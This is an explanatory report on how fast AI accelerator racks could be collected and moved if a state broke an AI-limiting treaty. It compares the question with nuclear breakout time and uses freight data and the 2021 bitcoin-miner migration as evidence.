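# How portable AI accelerators are, compared with fissile material and centrifuge cascades

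## Why it matters how fast AI chips can be moved

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and people usually compare the others with Nvidia's H100. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of accelerators at once, so these chips are an obvious thing for governments to count and limit if they ever decide to hold back AI development by treaty. No such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted some. One difficulty with these drafts, as with arms control in general, is that a member can change its mind.

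Suppose that the United States, China and most other states have agreed to cap AI training. Inspectors have counted the chips, but nobody has scrapped them, because the agreement still lets people run existing AI models, which also takes chips. Then one government, which already owns its chips, decides to leave. If the chips are in a few very large data centres, the government can expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run almost at once. If they are spread across hundreds of small sites, it has to collect them first, which gives other governments time to protest, impose sanctions, restart their own programmes or take harsher measures.

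Written rules do little to stop a government that decides to ignore them. One proposed rule is a common list of countries that may buy chips only under licence, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it appears difficult to make such agreements robust to a country that later decides to break them. Distance is a different kind of obstacle because a government can't remove it by changing its policy.

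### Chips, clusters and caps

A server is one boxed computer, typically with eight accelerators. A rack is a cabinet of servers. In recent designs, a rack holds about 72 accelerators, weighs more than a tonne and works as one machine. A training cluster is a set of accelerators networked closely enough to train one model together. Because chips differ in computing capacity, drafters count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the capacity of an H100 counts as two.

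The size of a training run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a cluster might sustain half of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would take 23 days to finish a run at the limit. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than six years, but 100,000 chips could finish it in 23 days, so a state that wants to train a large model has a strong reason to bring its chips together.

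An organization with chips at several sites could in principle leave them where they are and link the sites by long-distance cable. But chips in a training run exchange intermediate results constantly, and slow links leave them idle much of the time. The location of the chips will matter less as engineers get better at working around this.

An agreement could consolidate chips in a few monitored facilities or disperse them among many supervised sites, each too small for a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues want consolidation, and so does the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its Plan A, which Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), would move nearly all existing chips into licensed data centres that the other side audits. Consolidation makes inspectors' work easier, but it leaves whoever controls the building with a working training cluster, or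 something close to one. Dispersal avoids this, but gives inspectors many more sites to watch.

### Breakout time

Diplomats faced a similar question over Iran's nuclear programme, where they worried about "breakout time", commonly defined as the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb. Kelsey Davenport uses this definition in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), and explains that the measure appeals to policymakers because a single number gives them a time frame for intervention. Before the interim deal of 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened it to about twelve months. By May 2025, long after that deal had collapsed, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional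 Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

Davenport has two criticisms of how people use breakout time, and both apply to AI. First, it covers only the time needed to produce the nuclear material. Iran would still have had to turn uranium gas into metal, shape a core, assemble the rest of the weapon and fit it to a missile, which former US officials thought could take about a year. Second, breakout time doesn't measure whether a country intends to build a bomb. Iran's fell from about twelve months to between three and six in the year or so before June 2020, but Davenport saw no sign that its leaders had moved any closer to building one.

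For AI, breakout time runs from the decision to break the agreement until the prohibited model exists. A state whose chips are dispersed has to get through five stages:

1. Removal. Crews shut the machines down, disconnect power, cooling and network cables, and pack up the servers or whole racks.
2. Transport. Trucks or aircraft carry them to the receiving site.
3. Installation. Crews put the racks in place and connect them again.
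4. Commissioning. Engineers test the machines, find what the journey broke or shook loose, and repair or replace parts until the cluster runs reliably.
5. The training run.

Reassembly time includes every step up to the start of the training run. Only transport depends directly on distance, though removing chips from many sites is also slower and harder to organise than removing them from one.

The stages overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total time. One crew can install the first racks while another is still packing the last. For a large number of chips, reassembly takes roughly as long as the first batch needs to get through all the stages, plus the number of remaining chips divided by the daily rate of the slowest stage. If, for illustration, installers can handle 2,000 accelerators a day and the other crews can keep up, 50,000 accelerators need about 25 days of installation.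 A road journey of three days instead of one adds two days to the total. Distance would matter much more if trucks were so scarce that transport became the slowest stage.

### What the other states do with the time

The response window is the time the other parties have to act after a breach begins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both keep adding computing capacity during the pause, so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it reaches the leader's frozen level. It would take 12 months at the start of the pause but 5.74 months two years in. A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once the window drops below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9.

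Gan's model assumes that the follower's chips are installed and available from the first day of the breach. If the follower first had to spend a month collecting them, and nothing else in the model changed, the window would stay above 6.89 months until about month 23 (interpolating between Gan's figures). Each month of reassembly time would then extend the agreement by roughly four months, and a few days would extend it by a few weeks. Gan says the calibration is illustrative. It assumes, among other things, that computing capacity doubles every six months, and a real agreement might well stop that growth. The ratio is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that it is worth knowing whether reassembly would take a week or two months.

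Inspectors also need to know how fast chips can be moved so that they can decide how often to visit. Mauricio Baker reviews half a century of nuclear inspections in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits a declared site often enough to notice missing material before anyone could finish a weapon with it, usually every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics answer that modern enrichment has become too fast for those intervals. The same logic would apply to dispersed chips. If a state could collect them in two weeks and train a model in another three weeks, a visit every three months could come too late, and inspectors would need cameras, seals or people permanently on site.

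With that kind of supervision, the departing state could hardly hide the start of the breach, because the supervisors would be present when it began removing the chips. The other states could then use all of the reassembly time to respond. If the supervisors noticed nothing until the cluster was running, the time spent on reassembly would not have helped the other states.

### A receiving site that is ready

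All the estimates of reassembly time that follow are for a receiving site that already has the power, cooling and network equipment for every incoming chip.

Construction takes so long that including it in the estimate would outweigh everything else. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that states give four months' notice before withdrawing from an AI agreement, a figure based on building times. Finke considers how much warning members would need to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips and is starting to build facilities for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Construction takes this long however far the chips have to travel. Leaving it out isolates the work that depends on where the chips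 were and how many places they were in.

The assumed case is also the one the other states should worry about most, since a departing government with any foresight would prepare the site before it announced anything. It might not have to build much, because an agreement that dispersed the chips of today's big data centres would leave the halls, substations and cooling plant in place unless it also required the owners to dismantle them. If a state has no such hall, the estimates will be too short, possibly by many months.

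### The comparison with uranium

The best-known argument for handling AI chips like bomb material is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They focus more on smuggling than on treaties, and have little faith in a moratorium among great powers. They argue that states should know where every high-end chip is, much as they track shipments of nuclear material, and keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. In their comparison, the amount of computing power affects how capable an AI model is, as the amount of fissile material affects the force of a bomb, and making chips corresponds to enriching uranium.

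Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. The IAEA estimates that one weapon takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics think a competent designer could use much less. Baker notes that inspectors concentrate on fissile material mainly because getting it is the hardest step in making a bomb. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which helps inspectors. The quantities are tiny as cargo, since uranium is so dense that a bomb's worth of the metal would fit into a two-litre bottle.

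Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most power reactors use fuel below 5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent or above is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Most of the effort goes into the early stages of enrichment. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of other uranium for every atom of uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment it has four, so nearly all of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. That is why the Arms Control Association estimates that reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

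Uranium is usually enriched in gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle with a little more uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas on to the next and sends the depleted gas back. The piping determines how enriched the final product is, so centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make weapons material if they are rearranged.

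A nuclear programme has a stock of finished or half-finished material, and equipment that produces more. According to the Congressional Research Service, breakout time depends on enrichment capacity and on the amount and concentration of the uranium a country already holds. The 2015 deal accordingly limited both Iran's centrifuges and its stockpile. Moving highly enriched uranium doesn't change how enriched it is, but a centrifuge that has been moved can't enrich anything until somebody has installed it, connected it to the other centrifuges and got the cascade running.

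Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to fissile material. The comparison works well enough for export control, because very few countries can build the plants that make chips, officials can count chips as they count kilograms, and a larger stock can do more. But it is misleading when the question is how easily chips can be moved, because a chip is then more like a centrifuge. Chips that have been moved have to be reinstalled in racks by the thousands, with power, cooling and a network, and then run for weeks to train a model. Centrifuges also have to be reinstalled and run before they produce anything. A cluster that serves users can often train models too, much as a cascade that makes reactor fuel can be switched to making weapons material.

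Chips also differ from uranium in that engineers can change how they behave. They are "not inert raw substances", as Hendrycks and colleagues put it. A chip could report its location, block connections to chips outside an approved list, or switch itself off after sustained, unannounced movement. A reliable movement lock would make transport the hardest of the five stages. But Hendrycks and colleagues propose these features mainly against smugglers, and they do not promise perfect security. Their location check, which relies on signal delays, is accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to detect that a chip has left the country. It would do much less against a government that gathers its own chips inside its own borders and whose engineers are free to work on the locks.

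If AI chips correspond to centrifuges, trained models correspond to the uranium stock, and a model is a file that can be sent across a continent by cable. Models could also shorten breakout time. A state that leaves the agreement keeps its permitted models and may be able to train them further instead of starting from nothing, just as Iran's 20 percent enriched uranium had already undergone most of the enrichment needed for a weapon. The size of that head start depends on how AI training works and cannot be estimated from the uranium figures.

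## Accelerator servers and racks as cargo

A crew emptying a data centre usually moves whole servers or racks rather than bare AI chips. The size and weight of this equipment determine how much of it fits on a truck and how much work it takes to get it there.

### From the server to the rack

The DGX H100, an air-cooled server with eight accelerators, is the standard machine of the H100 generation. Other makers build similar servers around the same eight-chip board, the HGX H100. According to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, the DGX H100 weighs 130 kilograms, measures 36 by 48 by 90 centimetres and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. NVIDIA recommends four servers per rack, or fewer where power or cooling is limited.

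With the next generation, Blackwell, NVIDIA began selling the rack as a single machine. The GB200 NVL72 has 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors in one cabinet. NVIDIA (2025) describes 18 compute trays, which are flat drawers holding four accelerators each, and nine switch trays that pass data between the accelerators. Copper wires at the back, bundled into cartridges, connect all the trays so that the 72 accelerators work as one. A metal bar distributes power up the rack, and pipes carry coolant to plates on the hottest chips. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts. It weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. Supermicro's *SuperServer SRS-GB200-NVL72* gives its size as 60 centimetres wide, 107 deep and 224 high.

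The GB300 NVL72 keeps this layout with a newer accelerator. The server maker HPE gives its weight as 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) with coolant, and its power draw as 132 kilowatts with peaks of about 155 kilowatts. HPE's version is 2.50 metres tall, while Lenovo lists its own at 2.29 metres. That difference can determine which aircraft doors a rack fits through.

The Vera Rubin NVL72, which reached customers in the second half of 2026, again has 72 accelerators. Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt* gives its weight as "nearly two tons", or about 1.8 tonnes if those are US tons. It draws roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Reference Architecture*, and is now entirely liquid-cooled.

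Prices are known less precisely, because large buyers negotiate their own. TweakTown puts a GB200 rack at $3 million. In STAT Times' *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map?* (2026), Kathy Liu of the freight company Dimerco says a fully outfitted rack costs close to $4 million. She doesn't name the model, but it is most likely the GB300.

This comparison of computing capacity across generations uses 8-bit arithmetic, the kind the H100 does fastest. NVIDIA's data sheet for the DGX H100 lists 32 petaFLOPS at that precision (32 × 10¹⁵ operations a second), or 4 per accelerator. Lenovo lists 10 for each accelerator in the GB300, 2.5 times as much. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) gives the same ratio for the GB200. Either rack has 72 accelerators and therefore counts as 72 × 2.5 = 180 H100-equivalents.

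Vera Rubin racks are harder to convert to H100-equivalents. Philpot's *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72* gives a training speed of 2.5 exaFLOPS (2,500 petaFLOPS) per rack, but for 4-bit numbers, a format the H100 doesn't support. On the GB300, 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the 4-bit speed. If the same holds for Vera Rubin, a rack would reach 1,250 petaFLOPS at 8 bits. An H100 reaches about 2 petaFLOPS on the same basis, which excludes the zero-skipping shortcut behind the 4 petaFLOPS in its data sheet. A Vera Rubin rack would therefore equal about 625 H100s. That estimate is generous, because the rack's advantage is smaller at 16-bit precision, which is still common in training.

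| | DGX H100 server | GB200 NVL72 rack | GB300 NVL72 rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Height × width × depth (m) | 0.36 × 0.48 × 0.90 | 2.24 × 0.60 × 1.07 | 2.29 × 0.60 × 1.07 | assumed same as GB300 |
| Weight (tonnes) | 0.13 | 1.36 | 1.5 with coolant | about 1.8 |
| Power draw (kW) | 10.2 | 120 | 132, peak 155 | 190–230 |
| Price | – | about $3 million | close to $4 million | – |
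| H100-equivalents | 8 | 180 | 180 | about 625 |
| H100-equivalents per tonne | 61 | 132 | 120 | about 350 |
| H100-equivalents per cubic metre | 52 | 126 | 122 | about 425 |

### Is newer hardware easier to carry?

Newer hardware clearly packs more computing capacity into a given weight and volume. A tonne of GB200 racks has about twice the capacity of a tonne of H100 servers, and a tonne of Vera Rubin racks has nearly six times as much. The table understates the change, because the rack weights include the frame, power supplies and internal switches, while the server weight leaves out the rack it sits in. The one small exception is the GB300, which is heavier than the GB200 and no faster at 8-bit arithmetic, though it improves on 4-bit arithmetic and memory.

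Newer racks can match a whole installation of older servers at a lower weight. The largest standard H100 cluster in NVIDIA's guide has 127 servers with 1,016 accelerators, and the servers alone weigh 16.6 tonnes. Six GB200 racks have slightly more capacity and weigh 8.2 tonnes. Two Vera Rubin racks have even more capacity and weigh 3.6 tonnes.

Newer hardware means fewer loads, but each one takes more equipment and care to move. A 130-kilogram server fits through an ordinary door, and a few people with a small lift can get it into a van. The newer racks are taller than most doorways and weigh more than many cars, so they can't be moved that way. Moving one requires a loading dock or something equivalent, a level route to it, and people who have moved such things before. If an agreement dispersed racks to many small sites, some of those sites might lack a dock or have steps between the dock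 and the racks.

### Packing a rack

Manufacturers mostly write instructions for delivering and installing racks, so anyone removing one has to work out much of the procedure by reversing those instructions.

After shutting the machines down, the crew disconnects the power and then the network cables. In HPE's version of the GB300 rack, eight power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current, and each has its own heavy supply cable. Each compute tray in a GB200 rack has four ports for the network between racks, which makes 72 connections per rack, not counting storage and management. Moving and reconnecting all these network cables would be tedious, but the crew can leave them behind if the receiving site has its own network ready.

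Draining the coolant, either deionised water or a mixture of water and glycol, before a move prevents freezing and leaks. Lenovo ships its racks without water, under pressurised nitrogen, and in that state they tolerate temperatures from −40 to 70 °C. With coolant inside, the lower limit is 5 or 10 °C, depending on the fluid, so moving an undrained rack is risky in winter or in an unheated hold. HPE sells a hand pump for filling and draining, and Lenovo's equipment list for service visits includes a compressor, a second pump, a spill kit and two 30-litre tanks for new and discarded coolant. The size of the tanks suggests that a rack contains tens of litres at most, so draining does little to reduce its weight.

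The crew then has to move the rack across the building. A GB200 rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and covers only 0.64 square metres, so it puts roughly 2.1 tonnes on each square metre of floor, several times what an ordinary office floor has to bear. The wheels concentrate the load further while the rack is rolling. A purpose-built data centre can take this, but in a converted building the crew may have to lay plates along the route, or the lift may be too small.

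At the dock, the rack goes onto a shock-absorbing base and into a crate. In an older manual, HP says its racks can fly upright on an ordinary or shock pallet, or lying down in a crate. The new racks are heavier and have coolant pipes, so upright is the safer choice for them. HPE lists a special ramp for moving NVIDIA's racks into and out of their crates. Oracle's *Unpacking Information* warns that rocking or tilting a rack can make it fall and kill someone, and tells customers always to use professional movers.

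Oracle also tells customers to keep the brackets that hold the rack to its shipping pallet, because they can't order replacements. Planners moving thousands of racks could easily overlook this. Every rack arrived in a crate, but a data centre has little reason to store a few hundred crates for years. A government in a hurry could have new ones built, since they are only timber, foam and steel, but it would need to order them before the day of the move, and a large order might well attract attention.

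Most of what makes the 72 accelerators work together can stay inside the rack during the journey: the trays, switches, copper cartridges, power shelves and internal pipes. The cartridges matter most, because with them in place the crew doesn't have to rewire every accelerator on arrival. Storage systems, the switches and cables that connect racks to each other, and usually the cooling distribution unit travel separately. The cooling distribution unit moves heat from the rack's coolant into the building's water. In HPE's design it is a separate cabinet that serves up to eight racks, whereas Supermicro builds a smaller one into the GB200 rack. If the receiving site already has all the separate equipment, only the racks need to move.

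### Taking only the trays

The accelerators can also be moved without the rest of the rack. A GB300 compute tray weighs 29 kilograms, and Lenovo says technicians can remove one without draining the coolant because its pipe connections close automatically. The rack's 18 compute trays hold all 72 accelerators and together weigh 522 kilograms, about a third of the complete rack's weight. The remaining weight comes from the switches, frame, power equipment, cartridges and pipes.

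A crew could bring only the compute trays if the receiving site had racks of the same model that were complete except for the trays. The trays hold about 345 H100-equivalents per tonne before packing, nearly three times the figure for whole racks and close to that for Vera Rubin. Bringing only trays would also avoid the problems with docks, lifts and floors, since one person with a small lifting device can handle a tray. Lenovo already sells individually packaged spare trays, so shipping them this way is not unusual.

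Shipping the trays separately has the drawback of extra labour at both ends. Workers have to pull 18 trays per rack, pack them, unpack them and slide each one back onto its power, coolant and data connectors without bending anything. Moving the whole rack is probably quicker for a site with a good dock and crates to hand, but probably not for a small site on an upper floor. The option also matters to inspectors, because a state could keep a hall full of empty racks, which contain no accelerators, without violating an agreement that counted only accelerators.

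### Truckloads and planeloads

This estimate assumes a heavy truck that can carry 20 tonnes on a floor 16 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, roughly typical of an American long-distance trailer. It also assumes that a crated GB200 or drained GB300 rack weighs 1.6 tonnes, a crated Vera Rubin rack weighs 2 tonnes, and each crate takes up 1.2 by 1.5 metres of floor. The floor has room for 20 crates, in ten rows of two, but the weight limit allows only 12 GB300 racks, leaving two-fifths of those spaces empty.

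For H100 servers, the limit is floor space rather than weight. NVIDIA ships each one in a cardboard box on its own pallet, which brings the weight to 191 kilograms and the volume to 0.81 cubic metres, more than five times the volume of the server itself. The truck could carry 104 of these by weight, but its floor holds only 44, or 88 if the boxes can be stacked two high. A crew that left the servers in their racks, or wrapped them in blankets and packed them tightly, would fit more on board but probably break more of them.

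The Boeing 747 freighter is the obvious choice of aircraft. Network Airline Management's *Freighter Aircraft Fleet Configurations* lists a maximum payload of 126 tonnes and 30 pallet positions on the main deck. According to Atlas Air's *747-400F Specifications* (2018), each pallet measures 2.44 by 3.18 metres and can weigh up to 6.8 tonnes loaded. Four crated GB300 racks fit on one pallet, just under its weight limit. The main deck therefore has floor space for 120 racks, but the maximum payload, minus the weight of the pallets, allows only 76.

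This result holds fairly well even if the assumptions are off. If larger crates allowed only three racks to a pallet, the floor would hold 90 racks and weight would still be the limit. Floor space would become the limit, at 60 racks, only if the crates were so bulky that two filled a pallet. A few positions in the nose may be too low for an upright rack, but the aircraft would reach its weight limit before it needed them. Boeing's *747-8F Freighter* (2018) shows 34 main-deck positions in the newer model, so floor space is even less of a constraint there.

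Height limits which doors the racks fit through. The nose door is 2.48 metres high, according to atc-md.aero's *Aircraft Loading Configuration*. HPE's rack is too tall for it even without a crate, and Lenovo's would leave less than 20 centimetres for the crate's base and lid. Either rack fits through the side door, which is about 3.1 metres high. The doors to the lower holds are only 1.7 metres high, which is too low for upright racks but enough for boxed servers.

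| Load | Limit by weight | Limit by floor space | Accelerators carried | H100-equivalents carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, boxed DGX H100 servers, two high | 104 | 88 | 704 | 704 |
| Truck, crated GB300 racks | 12 | 20 | 864 | 2,160 |
| Truck, crated Vera Rubin racks | 10 | 20 | 720 | about 6,250 |
| 747, boxed DGX H100 servers, two high on the main deck | about 640 | 560 | 4,480 | 4,480 |
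| 747, crated GB300 racks | 76 | 120 | 5,472 | 13,680 |
| 747, crated Vera Rubin racks | 61 | 90 | 4,392 | about 38,000 |

The number of accelerators on a truck stays between 700 and 900 across generations, while the computing capacity on board rises almost ninefold. An inspector who based the expected length of a convoy on H100 servers would be looking for far too many trucks a few years later.

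A truck can carry roughly twice as many accelerators if it takes only the trays. If packing adds 50% to a tray's weight, much as it does for the DGX server, a 20-tonne load holds about 460 trays with 1,840 accelerators, equivalent to 4,600 H100s.

A 747 with a full payload can carry only about 109 tonnes of fuel, two-thirds of what its tanks hold, because of its weight limits. That is enough to cross a continent, so the limit would seldom matter to a government gathering chips inside its own borders. In most countries, trucks would move the chips in a day or two. Power at the destination is likely to matter more than flight range or driving time. A planeload of GB300 racks draws 10 megawatts when running, and a truckload draws 1.6, so a site that received a planeload every day would need another 10 megawatts of working power and cooling each day.

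### How racks travel now

Moving racks in bulk is already routine. Dimerco told STAT Times that it recently moved 320 server racks on a tight schedule, using the main decks of several 747 freighters. If these were GB300 racks, loaded 76 to an aircraft, the shipment would have taken five flights and carried 23,000 accelerators worth more than a billion dollars. Dimerco sends assembled racks by air, and empty racks and cabling by sea. It inspects and photographs the cargo before pickup, and plans how to load the pallets before booking the aircraft. Some equipment waits in warehouses in Singapore or San Francisco until the data centre is ready.

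Other freight companies offer similar services. Omni Logistics' *Melting Inventory* advertises charter flights from Taiwan for customers who can't wait for space on a scheduled service to ship their GB300 racks. FedEx's *Inside The AI Data Center Supply Chain* (2026) describes moving racks from aircraft to truck to data hall, using air-ride handling to cushion them against bumps and sensors to record shocks and tilting. According to FedEx, a large construction site can receive 500 to 1,000 deliveries of all kinds in a day. Among that many deliveries, the trucks bringing in a few hundred racks would hardly be noticeable.

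Freight costs almost nothing compared with the cargo. The global average spot rate for air cargo was $3.40 a kilogram in June 2026, according to Xeneta figures quoted by STAT Times. At that rate, flying a crated rack costs about $5,400, less than 0.2 percent of the price of a GB200 rack. Dimerco puts aircraft between Asia and the United States at about 90 percent full, so a private customer might have to wait for space. A government could requisition aircraft or move the racks by road.

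*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. This is another sign that such cargo travels in bulk.

### Damage on the way

How often racks arrive broken is much harder to establish. FedEx warns that a single jolt can damage a GPU, and Dimerco fits its crates with indicators that show whether they have been dropped or tipped. Neither gives a damage rate, and both sell careful handling, so they have a reason to stress how fragile the cargo is. Still, their precautions show that customers with millions of dollars in each crate will pay to reduce the risk. Since makers keep shipping fully assembled racks across the Pacific, losses with good packing can't be very high. Lenovo tests each rack at the factory and says customers can put it to work right away, which it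 would be unlikely to promise if many arrived broken.

A hurried removal would be rougher than a factory delivery. The crew might be using improvised crates and moving racks that have run hot for a year or two, with aged hoses and seals. The coolant connections are a plausible weak point. Early GB200 racks leaked there before mass production began, and TweakTown traces the leaks to branch pipes, quick connectors and hoses from outside suppliers. Those leaks came from faulty parts, not transport, but a crew moving a rack has to open and close some of the same connections.

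One damaged tray needn't hold up a whole rack for long. Lenovo advises customers to keep spare trays on site, at least 2 percent of the number in use, to cover ordinary breakdowns. If a journey broke 2 percent of the trays, a planeload of 76 racks would arrive with about 27 bad ones out of 1,368, and technicians could swap them in a few days once they had identified them. Intermittent faults are worse because engineers may not find them until the cluster has been running under load for some time. For example, a connector that has worked slightly loose may fail only when the rack is hot.

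## Two hurried moves of computers: bitcoin miners in 2021 and Twitter's servers in 2022

No government has yet had to gather AI chips in a hurry, but owners of other computers have moved their machines at short notice. In 2021 Chinese bitcoin miners had to move their machines abroad after the government banned bitcoin mining. In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter two months earlier, had its server racks trucked out of a data centre in Sacramento, days after his staff told him the move would take most of a year. The miners had more trouble finding buildings with enough power than transporting their machines, and Twitter's engineers had more trouble with software that still relied on the old site.

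### China switches off its miners

A bitcoin mining machine repeatedly guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and its owner earns bitcoin when a guess is right. The industry measures capacity in exahashes per second (EH/s), or 10¹⁸ guesses per second. Miners solve the puzzles faster when more machines are running, so anyone can use public records to estimate the world's total capacity almost day by day, but AI chips leave no such record.

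*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) dates China's ban on bitcoin mining to 21 May 2021, when a committee of the State Council promised a crackdown. About 90 percent of Chinese mining was in four provinces, whose governments issued their own orders between 25 May and 18 June. Sichuan, the last to act, told electricity companies to stop supplying miners immediately.

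Worldwide capacity fell by almost two-thirds, from a seven-day average of 190 EH/s at its peak in May to 69 EH/s at its low in June, according to Hashrate Index's *Quarter 3 Report* (2021). It was back to 140 EH/s by the end of September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), based on the university's index of bitcoin's electricity use, gives 194 EH/s for 21 December. The recovery took about six months from the low, or seven from the announcement of the ban.

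The Cambridge index also estimates each country's capacity, using the internet addresses of miners who belong to a few large pools. *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) quotes its figure for China in May 2021: 70.9 EH/s, or 44 percent of the world total. The figure was zero in July and August, then 30 EH/s in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have set up so many hidden sites in a month. They think it likely that a fair number of Chinese miners never stopped, and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location until they felt safer.

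| Country | August 2021 (EH/s) | January 2022 (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 |
| China | 0 reported | about 40 |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 |
| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 |

Counts of the machines are less complete. The Financial Times found that 14 of the largest mining companies had moved more than two million machines out of China, as Mott reports in *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*. Notebookcheck gives the newspaper's figures for the main destinations as 205,000 machines for Russia, 87,849 for Kazakhstan and 87,200 for the United States. Together these make up less than a fifth of the total. The Kazakh figure is the sum of two companies' shipments, 80,000 and 7,849, which ForkLog's *Russia receives applications to host 1.8 million miners* (2021) lists separately. The reporters evidently counted the shipments they could trace,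 so the figures don't reliably show where most of the machines went.

### Freight

One person can carry a mining machine. The Antminer S19 Pro, a common model at the time, weighs 15.2 kilograms. CoinDesk (2021) describes a freight company in Guangzhou that was flying three tonnes of machines (about 200) to Maryland and advertised prices as low as $9.37 a kilogram. At that price, flying one machine would cost about $142.

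*Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in 'Great Mining Migration'* (Ostroff and Yu, 2021) reports that a new machine could cost $12,000, so air freight added little more than 1 percent. The 25 percent US tariff on computers from China added far more, $3,000 on a machine of that value, and some owners sent their machines by complicated routes to avoid it. Others chose sea freight, at a time when the pandemic had made shipping slow and expensive.

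The machines needed some care before they could travel. Ostroff and Yu describe a Shenzhen warehouse whose workers cleaned, tested, repaired and repacked machines that had arrived dirty and rusty from rural sites. Shaking easily damages mining machines, so packing took time.

Two million machines at 15 kilograms each weigh 30,000 tonnes, which would fill about 240 Boeing 747 freighters to their maximum payload. Over six months, that would be four flights every three days. The world's air freight companies could have handled it if the owners had been willing to pay and had somewhere to send the machines.

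### Months of waiting for power

A company that had prepared a site could move quickly. BIT Mining's Sichuan data centre lost power on 19 June 2021, and by 21 June the company had delivered 320 machines to Kazakhstan, according to CoinDesk's *Chinese Bitcoin Mining Company Delivers First Machines to Kazakhstan* (2021). Two days is so short that the machines may already have been on their way. CoinDesk's *BIT Mining Buys 2,500 More Mining Machines for Kazakhstan Data Center* (2021) reports that the company had 3,819 machines installed there by 28 July. Its vice president, Danni Zheng, said in Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining* (2021) that the company had decided before the ban to build in Kazakhstan.

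Bit Digital, a New York company with most of its machines in China, waited much longer. It had been moving machines to North America since October 2020, and stopped operating in China on 21 June 2021. The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US* reports that nine days later, 9,484 machines were still in China and 14,500 were in transit or awaiting installation in the United States. The company had sold about 11,000 others, which it considered too unprofitable or otherwise unsuitable to move. A government in a hurry might similarly collect its newest accelerators first, because they pack the most computing capacity into each truck.

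Bit Digital hoped to have all its machines in North America by the end of September. The last of them had left China by then, but only 79 percent had arrived, according to Forkast. The rest took until mid-November. The physical move lasted almost five months from the shutdown, about seven weeks longer than planned.

Most of the machines then stood idle. In mid-March 2022, four months after the last ones arrived, Bit Digital had only 39 percent of its fleet running, as Gkritsi (2022) reports in *Bit Digital Has Deployed 39% of Its Crypto Mining Rigs*. That was 11,174 machines, but the company already had about 8,500 installed in North America before the shutdown, so it had added fewer than 3,000 in nearly nine months. The company blamed the time it takes to secure electricity and develop buildings, and it didn't expect all of its planned hosting capacity until the end of 2022.

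The shortage of hosting space was widespread. Compute North, which housed machines for Bit Digital and others, told Ostroff and Yu that it had more requests from Chinese miners than it could accept. The Russian host BitRiver told ForkLog that it had received applications to host 1.8 million machines. BitRiver had expanded from 150 to 600 megawatts, enough for about 185,000 machines at 3.25 kilowatts each, or about a tenth of that number. In North America, Hashrate Index found plenty of power but too few racks and buildings, and many large miners were building warehouses that wouldn't open until the first half of 2022.

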